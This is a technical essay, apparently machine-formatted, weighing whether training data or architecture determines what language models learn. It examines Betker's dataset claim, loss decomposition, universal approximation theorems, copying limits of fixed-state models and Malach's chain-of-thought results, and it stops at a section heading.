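# Does data or architecture determine what a neural network learns? The versions of the claim and the evidence for each

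## The claim and the versions that are run together

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers first choose the network's design, then an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the network does well on a collection of examples. Both the design and the examples shape what the network learns, and researchers have long argued about which matters more. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, the answer affects whether a laboratory should focus on designing better networks or gathering better text.

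James Betker gave one of the bluntest answers in a June 2023 blog post, *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. Betker reported that, given enough weights and training time, "pretty much every model" trained on the same dataset converges to the same point, even when the training settings are very different. Betker concluded that the dataset determines a model's behavior and "nothing else" does. On this view, a name like ChatGPT or Claude refers to a dataset rather than to a particular set of weights.

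The post's only concrete evidence is two sentences about image generators. Betker wrote that large convolutional networks that generate by diffusion (starting from noise and removing it step by step) produce the same images as generators built on vision transformers, and that models that generate an image piece by piece produce the same images as diffusion models. Betker gave no measurements. Willison (2024) quoted the post on a software blog the following April, keeping the general conclusion but leaving out both sentences about images.

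Before Betker, Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* suggested that cultivating good training sets might speed up AI breakthroughs by an order of magnitude compared with purely algorithmic advances. That claim is about what speeds up progress, while Betker's is about what trained models end up learning. People use the same slogan for both, and for at least two other claims. Telling them apart takes a few definitions.

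### Architecture, data, loss and compute

A network's architecture is the set of operations it applies and the way they are connected, both fixed before training. Most large language models are transformers. In a transformer, an operation called attention gives the computation at each token (a word or a piece of one) direct access to all earlier tokens. Mamba, a rival architecture, is one of the linear models, which compress the earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. The data distribution is the source of the training examples, as opposed to the finite sample a model is trained on. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

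A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so the loss is small for a confident correct guess and grows as the model puts more probability on wrong tokens. The pretraining loss is this loss averaged over held-out text from the training distribution, measured in nats per token.

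Part of that loss has nothing to do with the model. Suppose that after a certain phrase the next word is "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, and that nothing earlier in the text helps to tell which. A model that gives "yes" the probability $q$ has the average loss

$$L(q) = -0.8 \ln q - 0.2 \ln(1-q).$$

A model that guesses fifty-fifty scores 0.693 nats. Moving to $q = 0.6$ brings the loss down to 0.592, and the true value, $q = 0.8$, brings it to 0.500. No value of $q$ does better. To see why, write $p$ for the true probability, then add and subtract the loss of a perfect model:

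$$L(q) = \underbrace{-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)}_{\text{irreducible loss}} + \underbrace{p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}}_{\text{excess loss}}.$$

The first part does not contain $q$, so no model can change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model's. Since $\ln x \le x-1$, the negative of this divergence is at most $(q-p)+(p-q)=0$, so the divergence is never negative. It is zero only at $q=p$. The model at 0.6 therefore has a loss of 0.592, of which 0.500 is irreducible and 0.092 is excess.

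The same split applies to real text, averaged over all contexts. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) states it as an exact identity that holds for any model, with a first term that depends only on the task distribution. The vocabulary goes back to *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which uses the terms irreducible and reducible loss. This report calls reducible loss "excess loss".

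The split is exact, but nobody can measure the two parts separately for a real model, because nobody knows the true distribution of text. Researchers estimate the floor by fitting a curve to the losses of many models and extrapolating. The best-known fit, from the 2022 DeepMind project that produced the Chinchilla model, put the floor at 1.69 nats per token. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data, found that the original optimizer had stopped too early, and got 1.82. For a model of Chinchilla's size (70 billion weights, 20 training tokens per weight), the excess loss, which reflects how much the model still had to learn, is about 0.23 nats under the first fit and about 0.16 under the second, almost a third less.

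More recent estimates are still too loose to settle whether today's models have reached the point to which all models converge. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) fitted a loss floor of 0.317 nats per byte on web text from August 2026, with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.334. The top of the range is the lowest loss they measured for any model, that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, so that model's excess loss could be anything from zero to about a fifth of its total loss.

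Similarly shaped loss curves are also doubtful evidence of convergence. Their diminishing returns may come from the logarithmic loss, in which case two architectures with such curves need not have learned the same things. Cho (2020), in *Scaling laws of recovering Bernoulli*, considered a learner with no network, which estimates the bias of a coin by counting heads. After $N$ tosses, another $\Delta$ tosses change the loss by an amount proportional to $\Delta/N$, so returns diminish there too. Cho called the derivation shaky, and it is only a sketch.

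### Four versions of the claim

Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the predictions of trained models with architectures $A$ and $B$, and let $L(q)$ be the loss of a set of predictions $q$. Let $L_A(C)$ and $L_B(C)$ be the losses that the two architectures reach on the same data with compute $C$.

1. The limit version: if both architectures are sufficiently expressive, $q_A$ and $q_B$ converge to the same predictions as data, size and training grow without bound.
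2. The equal-compute version: $L_A(C) \approx L_B(C)$ at every budget $C$.
3. The equal-loss version: if $L(q_A) = L(q_B)$ after training on the same data, the two models behave the same.
4. The comparative version: among actual models, differences in data explain more of the differences in behavior than differences in architecture do.

The usual reason for believing the limit version is that both sets of predictions approach the true distribution, but this requires an assumption. Henighan and colleagues had to assume that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data could model the distribution exactly in order to interpret the floor of their fitted loss curve as the entropy of the data.

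*Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020), an OpenAI paper, is an early source of the equal-compute version. It reported that loss depends on model size, dataset size and compute, while details such as the network's width or depth have minimal effects within a wide range. These findings concern variation among transformers, so they don't establish that other architectures would perform the same, and experiments have measured a gap between transformers and LSTMs, an older recurrent design.

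The comparative version is the weakest of the four in that it allows architecture to matter a great deal, as long as data matters more. But it is neither true nor false until someone specifies which models are being compared. Data will explain nearly all the differences among ten transformers trained on ten different corpora, but it can't explain any of the differences among ten architectures trained on the same corpus.

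Betker's sentences make different versions of the claim. The convergence claim is the limit version, because it assumes enough weights and enough training time. The remark about image generators is closest to the equal-loss version, because it concerns finite models that already work well, but Betker reported no losses. The comparison of piecewise generation with diffusion is strictly about ways to train and sample, not architecture. The closing remark about ChatGPT and Claude is at most the comparative version, that these products differ mostly because of their data.

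"Nothing else" is stronger than any of the four versions because it has no conditions. The limit version supports it only in the limit. To conclude that architecture doesn't matter for the finite models people use, someone with a fixed budget must also assume that the architectures reach the same loss for that budget and that models with the same loss behave the same.

The post also doesn't assert the first of those premises. Betker described everything other than the dataset as a means of efficiently delivering compute to approximating that dataset. If architecture is a means to efficiency, some architectures can be more efficient than others, and the equal-compute version can be false even if the rest of the post is true. Readers who take the post as a reason to stop working on architectures are assuming the equal-compute version, which the post doesn't claim.

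A later essay, Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*, runs together the comparative and limit versions of the claim. Its author argues that each of four breakthroughs, from deep networks to reasoning models, opened up a new source of data, and that changing the data makes the biggest difference "by-and-large". This is the comparative version. The author then describes how researchers spent about a year adjusting a state-space model (the family that includes Mamba) until it performed about as well as the original transformer trained on the same data. The author takes this as a hint that there is an upper bound to what a model can learn from a given dataset, which is the limit version.

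The inference is weak. The identity above does imply such a bound, but two models can tie while both are still far from it. It is also odd to cite a year of adjusting the architecture in hundreds of ways as evidence that architecture doesn't matter.

### Why one version does not bring the others with it

Invented architectures can show that the three main versions are independent. The first two, Ash and Birch, have excess losses that fall in proportion to $C^{-0.10}$ and $C^{-0.05}$ respectively, where $C$ is compute. Both losses go to zero as compute grows, so the limit version is true of them. But halving the excess loss requires multiplying compute by about a thousand ($2^{10}$) for Ash and about a million ($2^{20}$) for Birch, so no developer would be indifferent between them.

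Now take Cedar and Elm, and a kind of text in which 95% of tokens are ordinary prose and 5% repeat a name or number stated earlier. At a certain budget the two models have these excess losses, in nats per token:

| | Ordinary tokens | Repeated tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.195 |
| Elm | 0.15 | 1.05 | 0.195 |

Cedar and Elm have equal losses but different skills. When the earlier text fully determines a repeated token, Cedar typically gives the correct token a probability of about 90%, and Elm about 35%. Elm is somewhat better at prose but much worse at copying something like a phone number. If all these loss figures also shrink by the same factor as compute grows, Cedar and Elm have equal losses at every budget and the same limit. Both the limit version and the equal-compute version then hold, but the equal-loss version fails at every finite budget.

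The numbers are made up, but the pattern has a known mechanism. The Kempner Institute's *Repeat After Me* explains that a state-space model has a fixed-size memory, so it cannot store or reliably copy an input too long to fit in that memory. A transformer doesn't have this limit because it can access the input itself.

In the last pair, Fir and Oak give the same probability to every token whenever their losses are equal, but Oak needs ten times as much compute to reach any given loss. So the equal-loss version of the claim is true for this pair, but the equal-compute version is false. If Oak's loss also stopped falling 0.1 nats above the floor while Fir's continued to fall, the limit version would be false too, though the two would still give the same probabilities at every loss both can reach.

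The versions coincide at one point, when excess loss is exactly zero. Every model's predictions then equal the true distribution, so models with equal loss at this floor make equal predictions on text from that distribution. This is probably why people run the versions together. Cedar and Elm show how much the versions can differ when excess loss is above zero.

### Which architectures, and which behavior?

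Each version of the claim still leaves two matters of scope open. One is the range of architectures. The claim is false if it covers every architecture. A network that processes each token separately can at best learn how often each token follows the current one. More data won't help, because information from the earlier text never reaches the prediction. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mention an even simpler case, a model that ignores the context and always predicts the overall frequency of each token. Its probabilities are correct on average, but they don't reflect how the context changes which tokens are likely.

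A more reasonable range is any competently tuned architecture that can use the whole context. The claim then depends heavily on what counts as competent tuning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a comparison of architectures at 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, lists ways in which such comparisons go wrong: inherited baselines may be undertuned, published designs may differ in how they allocate parameters or memory, and a single run may happen to produce an unusually good checkpoint. Its plain 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 2.5 points above Nvidia's transformer baseline, which had the same data and budget. Someone testing a new architecture against the weaker baseline could have credited those 2.5 points to the new design. Poor tuning can also hide a real advantage.

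The narrowest range of architectures the claim could cover is transformer-like ones, and Betker's later writing points toward that reading. In the post *Learned Structures* (March 2024), Betker wrote that only a few kinds of architectural change meaningfully affect performance across model scales. Some improve numerical stability during training. Others give parts of the data new ways to interact that the network can learn to use. Betker's examples are attention and mixture of experts, in which the network selects which weights to apply according to its input. Betker acknowledged having no empirical proof of why these help. Accepting that a few kinds of architectural change matter is still far from claiming that data matters and "nothing else" does.

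The claim also depends on what counts as behavior. It can mean a model's typical outputs, its benchmark scores, the particular errors it makes, or the mechanism inside it, and models that match on one of these may still differ on another. For example, two models that each answer 70 of 100 exam questions correctly may miss different questions, so that there are as many as 60 questions that only one of them gets right.

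Image classifiers provide an example at the far end of this range. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* compares two families of models with similar accuracy and reports striking differences in their internal representations, which are more uniform across layers in the transformers. If behavior includes mechanism, these models behaved differently despite performing similarly on the same task. This doesn't contradict Betker's claim, which was about the images a generator produces.

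### Betker's clarification, and the charge of circularity

When the 2023 post was discussed on the forum Hacker News, Betker narrowed the claim on both counts. Replying to one objection, Betker agreed that architecture of course matters and said that comparing a convolutional network with a transformer is unfair. Betker meant the claim to apply to two networks that have the same basic components, are large enough, and train for long enough on the same dataset, and used "behavior" to mean a model's typical response, averaged over samples from the model. Betker held that the behavior of two such networks is often shockingly similar.

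Betker also proposed a test that compares two pairs of models, all with the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The first pair would be a Mamba model and a transformer, both trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. The second pair would be two transformers, one trained on the Pile and the other on Reddit comments. Betker would bet heavily that the average responses of the first pair would be nearly identical and those of the second pair quite different.

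This is a good test of a much narrower claim than the original post's. It tests the comparative version on one pair of architectures and one pair of datasets, and the result depends heavily on which pairs are chosen. Reddit comments are among the most distinctive kinds of text. Mamba and the transformer are both modern, well-tuned language architectures, and in *Learned Structures* Betker had half-jokingly described Mamba as a reinvention of an existing structure. If the test used two similar web crawls and compared a transformer with a network without attention, the bet might well go the other way. The test also matches models on an exam score, so it provides no direct evidence about models with equal loss. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) has since come close to carrying out the first half of the test, by training a transformer,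 a Mamba model and a third, recurrent architecture on identical sequences of text in the same order.

The discussion produced two useful objections. The first, which prompted Betker's concession, was that a large, deep network of plain layers with no attention would trail a transformer however much data it was trained on, because it cannot combine information from different tokens. This is correct for a network that processes each token separately, and it refutes the limit version. It is less clear for a plain network that takes in the whole context at once, since by universal approximation theorems such networks can in principle represent almost any function. The objection then becomes one about efficiency, and Betker's original wording already allowed for differences in efficiency.

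The second objection was that the test is circular, because a Mamba model trained until it is as good as a transformer will naturally be as good as a transformer. This objection would succeed if "behaves the same" meant "gets the same MMLU score", but that is not Betker's definition. Two models can match on one score and differ on others, as Cedar and Elm do despite their equal averages, and researchers regularly rely on this. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) compares a convolutional network and a vision transformer chosen for their similar accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, to see how they differ in other respects. Two models with the same exam score may likewise write differently, so Betker could lose the bet.

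The criticism is valid on another point. Matching the models first hides what it took to match them. If the Mamba model had needed five times the compute to reach the transformer's score, the test would give the same result and wouldn't show the fivefold difference, even though most people who work on architectures are looking for differences of that kind.

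## Proofs about unlimited data and unlimited model size

The limit version is the only one of the four with something close to a proof. The argument combines two facts: large enough networks can represent any prediction rule, and the true distribution has the lowest expected loss.

### Universal approximation

In 1989 George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved the first universal approximation theorems. These concern a plain network with one hidden layer, in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$, such as an S-shaped curve. Let $f$ be any continuous function on a closed and bounded region $K$, and let $\varepsilon$ be any tolerance above zero. Then some number of units $N$ and some choice of weights satisfy

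$$\left| f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x + b_i)\right| < \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } x \in K.$$

The reason is easy to see in one dimension. A steep S-curve is nearly a step from 0 to 1. Subtracting a slightly later step leaves a narrow block, and enough blocks of the right heights form a staircase that follows $f$. If the slope of $f$ is at most 1 in absolute value on the interval from 0 to 1, about 50 blocks keep the error near 0.01. The same resolution in ten dimensions takes $50^{10}$ blocks, or about $10^{17}$.

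*Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) proved a similar theorem for transformers. Its transformers are very narrow, with two attention heads of size one and four hidden units per feed-forward layer, but can be as deep as necessary. They can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded region if they have trainable position encodings (numbers added to each token to mark its place). The error is small on average over the region, but not necessarily at every point.

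The construction is a lookup table. Feed-forward layers round the input to a point on a grid. Attention layers then give each token a number that identifies both the token and the sequence it appears in, so "I" gets different numbers in "I am happy" and "I am Bob". Further feed-forward layers turn each number into the right output. For $n$ tokens with $d$ coordinates each and a grid spacing of $\delta$, the grid has $(1/\delta)^{dn}$ points, and the depth grows in proportion to $n(1/\delta)^{dn}$. Ten tokens with two coordinates each and a spacing of 0.1 give $10^{20}$ points. Yun and colleagues showed that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case, because a function known only to be continuous can take an unrelated value in every grid cell.

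All these theorems show that some network of some size has suitable weights, but they provide no way to find those weights and involve no training data. Yun and colleagues also noted that attention is not essential, since any component that can compute such sequence-specific numbers should preserve the result.

### From approximation to the limit version

To argue from universal approximation to the limit version, we fix a maximum context length, so there are finitely many contexts. Let $p(\cdot \mid x)$ be the true distribution of the next token after context $x$.

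1. Architecture $A$ is a universal approximator, so large enough networks come arbitrarily close to $p$. The lowest excess loss that $A$ can reach therefore goes to zero as size grows.
2. With unlimited data, the average loss on the training set equals the expected loss on the data distribution. The network with the lowest training loss then also has the lowest expected loss.
3. Assume that training finds this network. Its excess loss then goes to zero as size grows.
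4. Only $p$ has zero excess loss, as the previous section showed, so the predictions of $A$ converge to $p$ on every context that occurs in the data distribution.
5. The same reasoning applies to architecture $B$. Both sets of predictions converge to $p$, and therefore to each other.

The argument uses architecture only in step 1, as an assumption that every architecture being compared satisfies. That makes the conclusion almost trivial, and the argument works even without a neural network. Suppose a table has one row for every possible context, and each row records how often each token came next. With unlimited data, these frequencies also converge to $p$. But for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and contexts of ten tokens, the table has about $10^{47}$ rows, and it has no prediction for any context missing from its data. The table and a transformer are clearly not interchangeable even though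 both converge to $p$, so the limit version on its own can't show that two real architectures are interchangeable.

An estimator is universally consistent if it converges to the truth as its sample grows, whatever the distribution. In *Transformers Are Universally Consistent*, Ghosh, Bose and Das (2025) pointed out that universal approximation does not guarantee this property. They proved it for transformers on regression tasks with bounded inputs, but defined the estimator as the network with the lowest training error, which in effect assumes step 3. Their bound on the error shrinks as $t^{-1/(2d)}$, where $t$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the dimension of the vectors that represent them. With $d = 10$, halving the bound takes about a million times as many tokens ($2^{20}$). The true error may fall much faster, but the bound shrinks too slowly to be of much use.

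### Training may not find the right function

Step 3 is a big assumption. Parity, for example, is the task of telling whether a hidden subset of $n$ bits contains an odd number of ones. A circuit with a number of gates proportional to $\log n$ can compute it, but variants of gradient descent can need on the order of $2^n$ steps to learn it, as Malach (2023) recounts in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*. For 50 bits, that is about $10^{15}$ steps.

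Ordinary training fails here even though the dataset determines the answer and a small network can represent it. About 60 random examples are almost always enough to identify the hidden subset of the 50 bits, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, finds it immediately.

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) explains that, in principle, a number of examples proportional to $S$ is enough to learn any program of length $S$, because there are only so many programs that short. But no algorithm can always find a short program that fits the examples. The argument that the dataset determines what a model learns therefore also requires that training reliably finds what the dataset determines.

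### Equal limits can require very different amounts of data

Even where training succeeds, the limit version doesn't specify how much data each architecture needs. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that the difference can be very large. A fully connected network links every unit in a layer to all of that layer's inputs, while a convolutional network applies one small set of weights at each position along the input. A wide enough fully connected network can represent anything a convolutional one can, by setting some weights to zero and repeating others.

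In the paper's main task, the input is a list of $2d$ random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the network must predict whether the first or second half has the larger sum of squares. A two-layer convolutional network can learn this from a number of examples that doesn't depend on $d$. A fully connected network that starts from Gaussian random weights and trains by ordinary gradient descent needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as $d^2$, whatever its depth, width or learning rate. Making the input ten times as long therefore raises the minimum number of examples for the fully connected network roughly a hundredfold.

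The proof relies on a symmetry of the fully connected network. Rotating all the training and test inputs in the same way doesn't change the network's predictions, because its random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. The network therefore can't use the fact that the first $d$ coordinates belong together. To learn the original task, it must be able to learn every rotated copy equally well. Specifying a rotation in $d$ dimensions takes $d(d-1)/2$ numbers, and each label provides at most one bit of information, so the required number of examples grows with $d^2$ too.

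Adam, the adaptive form of gradient descent that most developers now use, breaks this symmetry, but its results still don't depend on the order of the inputs. For such methods, Li and colleagues proved a smaller gap on a simpler task, which is to tell whether the two white pixels in a one-dimensional image of $d$ pixels are adjacent or have one pixel between them. A fully connected network needs at least $d/10$ examples to get its error down to 25%. A convolutional network that fits $\log_2(1/\delta) + 2$ training examples makes no errors, with probability $1-\delta$. For 10,000 pixels and 99% confidence, the fully connected network needs at least 1,000 examples, while 9 are enough for the convolutional network.

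These tasks suit convolution, and scrambling the order of the pixels would remove its advantage. There are only $2d$ possible images, so a fully connected network can eventually memorize them all, and the two architectures then agree completely. The limit version of the claim describes only this eventual agreement, so it doesn't help someone who has 500 images.

### Inputs that the data never contains

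Step 4 covers only contexts that occur in the data distribution. Changing a model's predictions on any other input doesn't change its loss, so more data from that distribution doesn't constrain those predictions. Similarly, the universal approximation theorem guarantees nothing outside the region $K$.

Suppose the task is to output the input itself, and all the training inputs lie between 0 and 1. A network of S-shaped units can match this function arbitrarily closely on that range, and so can a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Far outside the range, the S-shaped units flatten out, so their network's output is nearly constant, while the ReLU network's output continues along a straight line. Both networks have the same training data, so the difference comes from the architecture.

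Web text may well be so varied that nearly every string has some small chance of occurring in it, as a defender of the claim could reply. Almost nothing would then lie strictly outside the distribution. But contexts that make up a billionth of the data get only a billionth of the weight in the average loss, so two models can disagree badly about them while both are very close to the lowest possible loss. Some of these contexts may be common in what users type.

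### Which size is unlimited?

"Unlimited model size" is ambiguous too, because size can mean the number of weights, the depth, or the amount of memory the network has for the input it is currently processing. If one of these stays fixed while the others grow, the limit version of the claim can be false.

Copying is the clearest case, and the proof by the Kempner Institute needs only counting. Suppose a model reads one token at a time and keeps a state of 1,000 bits. Its task is to repeat a random string over an alphabet of 32 symbols, each of which carries $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits. Once the model has read the string, everything it outputs depends on the state alone. It has $2^{1000}$ possible states, and so at most $2^{1000}$ possible outputs, while there are $2^{5L}$ strings of length $L$. Therefore

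$$P(\text{correct copy}) \le \frac{2^{1000}}{2^{5L}}.$$

At 200 symbols the bound equals 1, so perfect copying is still possible. At 201 symbols the model copies at most one string in 32 correctly, and at 210 fewer than one in $10^{15}$. This argument doesn't depend on the amount of training data or the number of weights, and it holds even if the model uses unlimited computation on each update of its state.

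A two-layer transformer can copy random strings with a width that grows only with the logarithm of their length. The Kempner Institute's construction finds where the last few output symbols appear in the original string, then outputs the symbol that follows them there. It can fail only if the same run of symbols occurs twice. For random strings of 1,000 symbols and runs of eight, the chance of that is below one in a million. The memory it needs grows in proportion to the length of the string.

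So a transformer and a fixed-state model can converge to the same predictions if the state grows along with the weights, but not if only the weights grow. How much this matters in practice depends on how much text the state can hold. A state of 1,000 32-bit values has room for about 2,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and for more tokens of ordinary text, which is partly predictable. But a model with enough room may not learn to use it, and experiments on trained linear models do find retrieval failures.

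*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) considers transformers, Mamba-type models and plain feed-forward networks with fixed depth and fixed numerical precision, whose width grows only polynomially with the length of the input. In a single pass, such a network can solve only problems that take a constant number of parallel steps. Some problems seem to require steps done one after another, such as predicting a late row of a cellular automaton, a grid in which simple rules compute each row from the one before. The conclusion that these networks can't solve such problems in a single pass depends on a widely believed but unproved conjecture. It also concerns the general problem, so many individual cases may have shortcuts. It doesn't contradict the 1989 theorems, because those allow the width to grow exponentially.

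Traditional recurrent networks don't have this limit because they update their state in sequence. A transformer can avoid it by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back in, which is called chain of thought.

### Malach's theorem

Malach's paper uses chain of thought to make the strongest theoretical case that architecture matters little. It concerns linear predictors, which are much simpler than the linear models in the rest of this report. A linear predictor scores each candidate token with a weighted sum of the earlier tokens' representations, then outputs the candidate with the highest score. Malach proved that for any function a computer can compute efficiently, there is a dataset from which a linear predictor can efficiently learn a close approximation. This result is much stronger than universal approximation because it also covers training.

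The exclusive-or function shows how this works. It outputs 1 if exactly one of two bits $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1, and no single linear threshold can compute it. Now let the predictor write an intermediate token $z$ before its answer $y$:

$$z = \mathbf{1}[x_1 + x_2 \ge 1.5], \qquad y = \mathbf{1}[x_1 + x_2 - 2z \ge 0.5].$$

The token $z$ is 1 only when both bits are 1, and subtracting it twice corrects the answer in that case. Each step is linear, and choosing the highest-scoring token adds the nonlinearity. Any efficient program can be turned into a circuit of such threshold gates. If the training text lists the output of every gate in order, learning the program reduces to learning many linear classifiers, which is easy. Gradient descent fails to learn parity from the answers alone, but parity becomes learnable with about $\log n$ intermediate tokens.

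Malach's experiments give more mixed evidence than the theorem. A 775-million-parameter network without attention got 96.9% of four-digit multiplications exactly right after training on worked solutions. That equaled Goat, a 7-billion-parameter transformer, while GPT-4 got 5.3%. But Malach's training examples spelled out more steps than Goat's, so both the data and the architecture differed. When Malach trained a 70-million-parameter transformer on the same worked solutions, it got 72% of the digits right, against 99.5% for the network without attention. These two networks differed greatly in size, so this comparison doesn't isolate architecture either.

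On a dataset of simple children's stories, a linear predictor with 162 million parameters often wrote grammatical text. GPT-4 graded its grammar at 6.3 on average, compared with 6.9 for a transformer with about a million parameters. The small transformer also scored higher on average for creativity, consistency and plot, although the grades varied a lot. It is impressive that a linear predictor can write stories at all, but these results give little support to the equal-compute version of the claim.

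### What the theorem requires of the data

The theorem proves only that a suitable dataset exists. In the proof, the dataset comes from a linear predictor that already computes the target function, and it includes every intermediate result in a form that another linear predictor can continue. Anyone who can produce such a dataset already has a program that computes the function. Malach acknowledged that this kind of data might be expensive or impossible to get.

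Most human text leaves out the intermediate steps. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, compare this to learning mathematics from a master's polished proofs without seeing the false starts. They prove that if the learner sees every step, the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on the number of steps. If it sees only final answers, the number of examples can grow in proportion to the number of steps, or at almost any slower rate, depending on the class of predictors. The computation required is a more serious obstacle than the number of examples. Joshi and colleagues show that, under a standard hardness assumption, no polynomial-time method can learn chains of linear threshold steps from answers alone, even to an accuracy only somewhat better than guessing.

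The number of intermediate steps that the training data must include depends on the architecture. Malach calls this number the length complexity of a task. If a predictor can compute the parity of $k$ bits in one step, it needs on the order of $n/k$ steps for the parity of $n$ bits. A predictor that handles a larger $k$ can therefore learn from text that includes fewer steps, although each step becomes exponentially harder to learn as $k$ grows. A dataset that is sufficient for one architecture may lack steps that another needs. I count this as evidence against the claim that data alone determines what a network learns.

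Malach's setup also gives the predictor separate weights for every step of the chain, as Joshi and colleagues point out, so the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of steps. Real language models use the same weights at every step, which removes most of that growth. The most recent result, from Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, removes it entirely with a practical method. They train several predictors on random resamples of the data and let them vote on each token. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the number of examples needed to reproduce whole chains with error $\varepsilon$ and probability $1-\delta$ is on the order of

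$$\frac{d_{\mathrm{VC}} + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

which is the best possible in general. Here $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$ is the VC dimension of the class of predictors, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The architecture defines the class, so it still affects how much data is needed, even though the length of the chain no longer does.

These bounds also assume that some predictor in the class generated the data, so the architecture is known to fit it, and that each context has exactly one correct next token, so the irreducible loss is zero. Neither assumption is safe for web text.

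Joshi and colleagues then set a more ambitious goal, that the number of examples should depend mainly on the length of a program and hardly at all on how long it runs. Linear thresholds that read only the last $d$ bits can't achieve this because those bits are their only memory, so they have the same limitation as the fixed-state model in the copying task. A suitable predictor has to use bits from far back in its own output and still be simple enough to learn from few examples. Joshi and colleagues constructed one, and found that attention arises naturally in it. Their result is a reason to prefer attention, and it comes from the same framework that Malach used to argue against the importance of architecture.

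### Why so few architectures work in practice

In theory, almost any architecture would work, but far fewer work in practice. A very wide network with one hidden layer can't build complex features out of simpler ones, so it represents layered structure very inefficiently. Adding depth helps, but signals and gradients can then explode or fade as they pass through the layers, which stalls training. To train very deep networks reliably, developers needed residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, and normalization, which keeps values in a workable range. The approximation theorems don't address these problems because they concern only whether suitable weights exist.

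A more plausible claim than the unrestricted limit version is that a broad class of architectures is expressive enough, trains stably and runs efficiently on parallel hardware. Transformers may simply be the first that anyone found. If so, other architectures in this class could replace them without much change in what a model eventually learns, and the choice between them would mostly affect efficiency.

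It is hard to say which architectures belong to the class. If the only test is whether an architecture performs as well as a transformer, the claim is true by definition. The ability to compute sequence-specific numbers is an independent test, but it covers only what a network can represent, not how well it trains. Yun and colleagues also tried replacements for attention that need less computation in BERT, a 12-layer transformer. Replacing attention with convolutions in the first one or two layers improved performance, but replacing it in more layers made performance worse. So even within one network, whether attention can be replaced depends on which layers are changed and how many.

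## What an equal loss does and does not guarantee mathematically

The limit version of the claim concerns models with no excess loss. Trained models usually have some, so the equal-loss version needs its own argument about how much two models' predictions can differ when both have an excess loss of $e$ on the same data.

### A bound on the difference

Total variation distance is a convenient measure of difference. For the predictions of models $A$ and $B$ after a context $x$, it is

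$$\mathrm{TV}(q_A,q_B)=\tfrac12\sum_y \left|q_A(y\mid x)-q_B(y\mid x)\right|,$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens $y$. It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next tokens. If the distance is 0.2 and one model gives a 70% chance that the next word is a verb, the other gives between 50% and 90%. Identical predictions have distance 0, and predictions with no overlap have distance 1.

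Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, relates this distance to the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

This holds for each context. The average of a set of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so a model with average excess loss $e$ is at most $\sqrt{e/2}$ from the true distribution, on average over contexts. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two models is at most the sum of their distances from $p$:

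$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{TV}(q_A,q_B)\le\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{TV}(q_A,p)+\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{TV}(p,q_B)\le 2\sqrt{e/2}.$$

If $e$ is 0.02 nats, the two models differ by at most 0.2 per token on average. If $e$ is 0.5 nats, the bound is 1, which holds for any two distributions, so it guarantees nothing. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the two estimates of excess loss given earlier (0.16 and 0.23 nats) give bounds of 0.57 and 0.68.

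The bound is close to the best possible when $e$ is small. Suppose the next token is a fair coin flip, and one model gives heads 60% while the other gives it 40%. Each has an excess loss of 0.0204 nats, and they are 0.2 apart, just under the bound of 0.202. For larger losses, Pinsker's inequality overstates how far apart two models can be, but not by much. Models that give heads 90% and 10%, for example, each have an excess loss of 0.51 nats and are 0.8 apart.

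This derivation does not require the two losses to be equal. If the excess losses are $e_A$ and $e_B$, the bound is $\sqrt{e_A/2}+\sqrt{e_B/2}$, which is small whenever both are low. Two models with excess losses of 0.01 and 0.02 are at most 0.17 apart, compared with a bound of 0.20 for two models that both have 0.02.

The bound assumes the worst case, in which the two models err in opposite directions. Models trained on the same data may well make the same mistakes, which would make them closer than the bound guarantees, but only experiments can show whether they do.

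### Long answers

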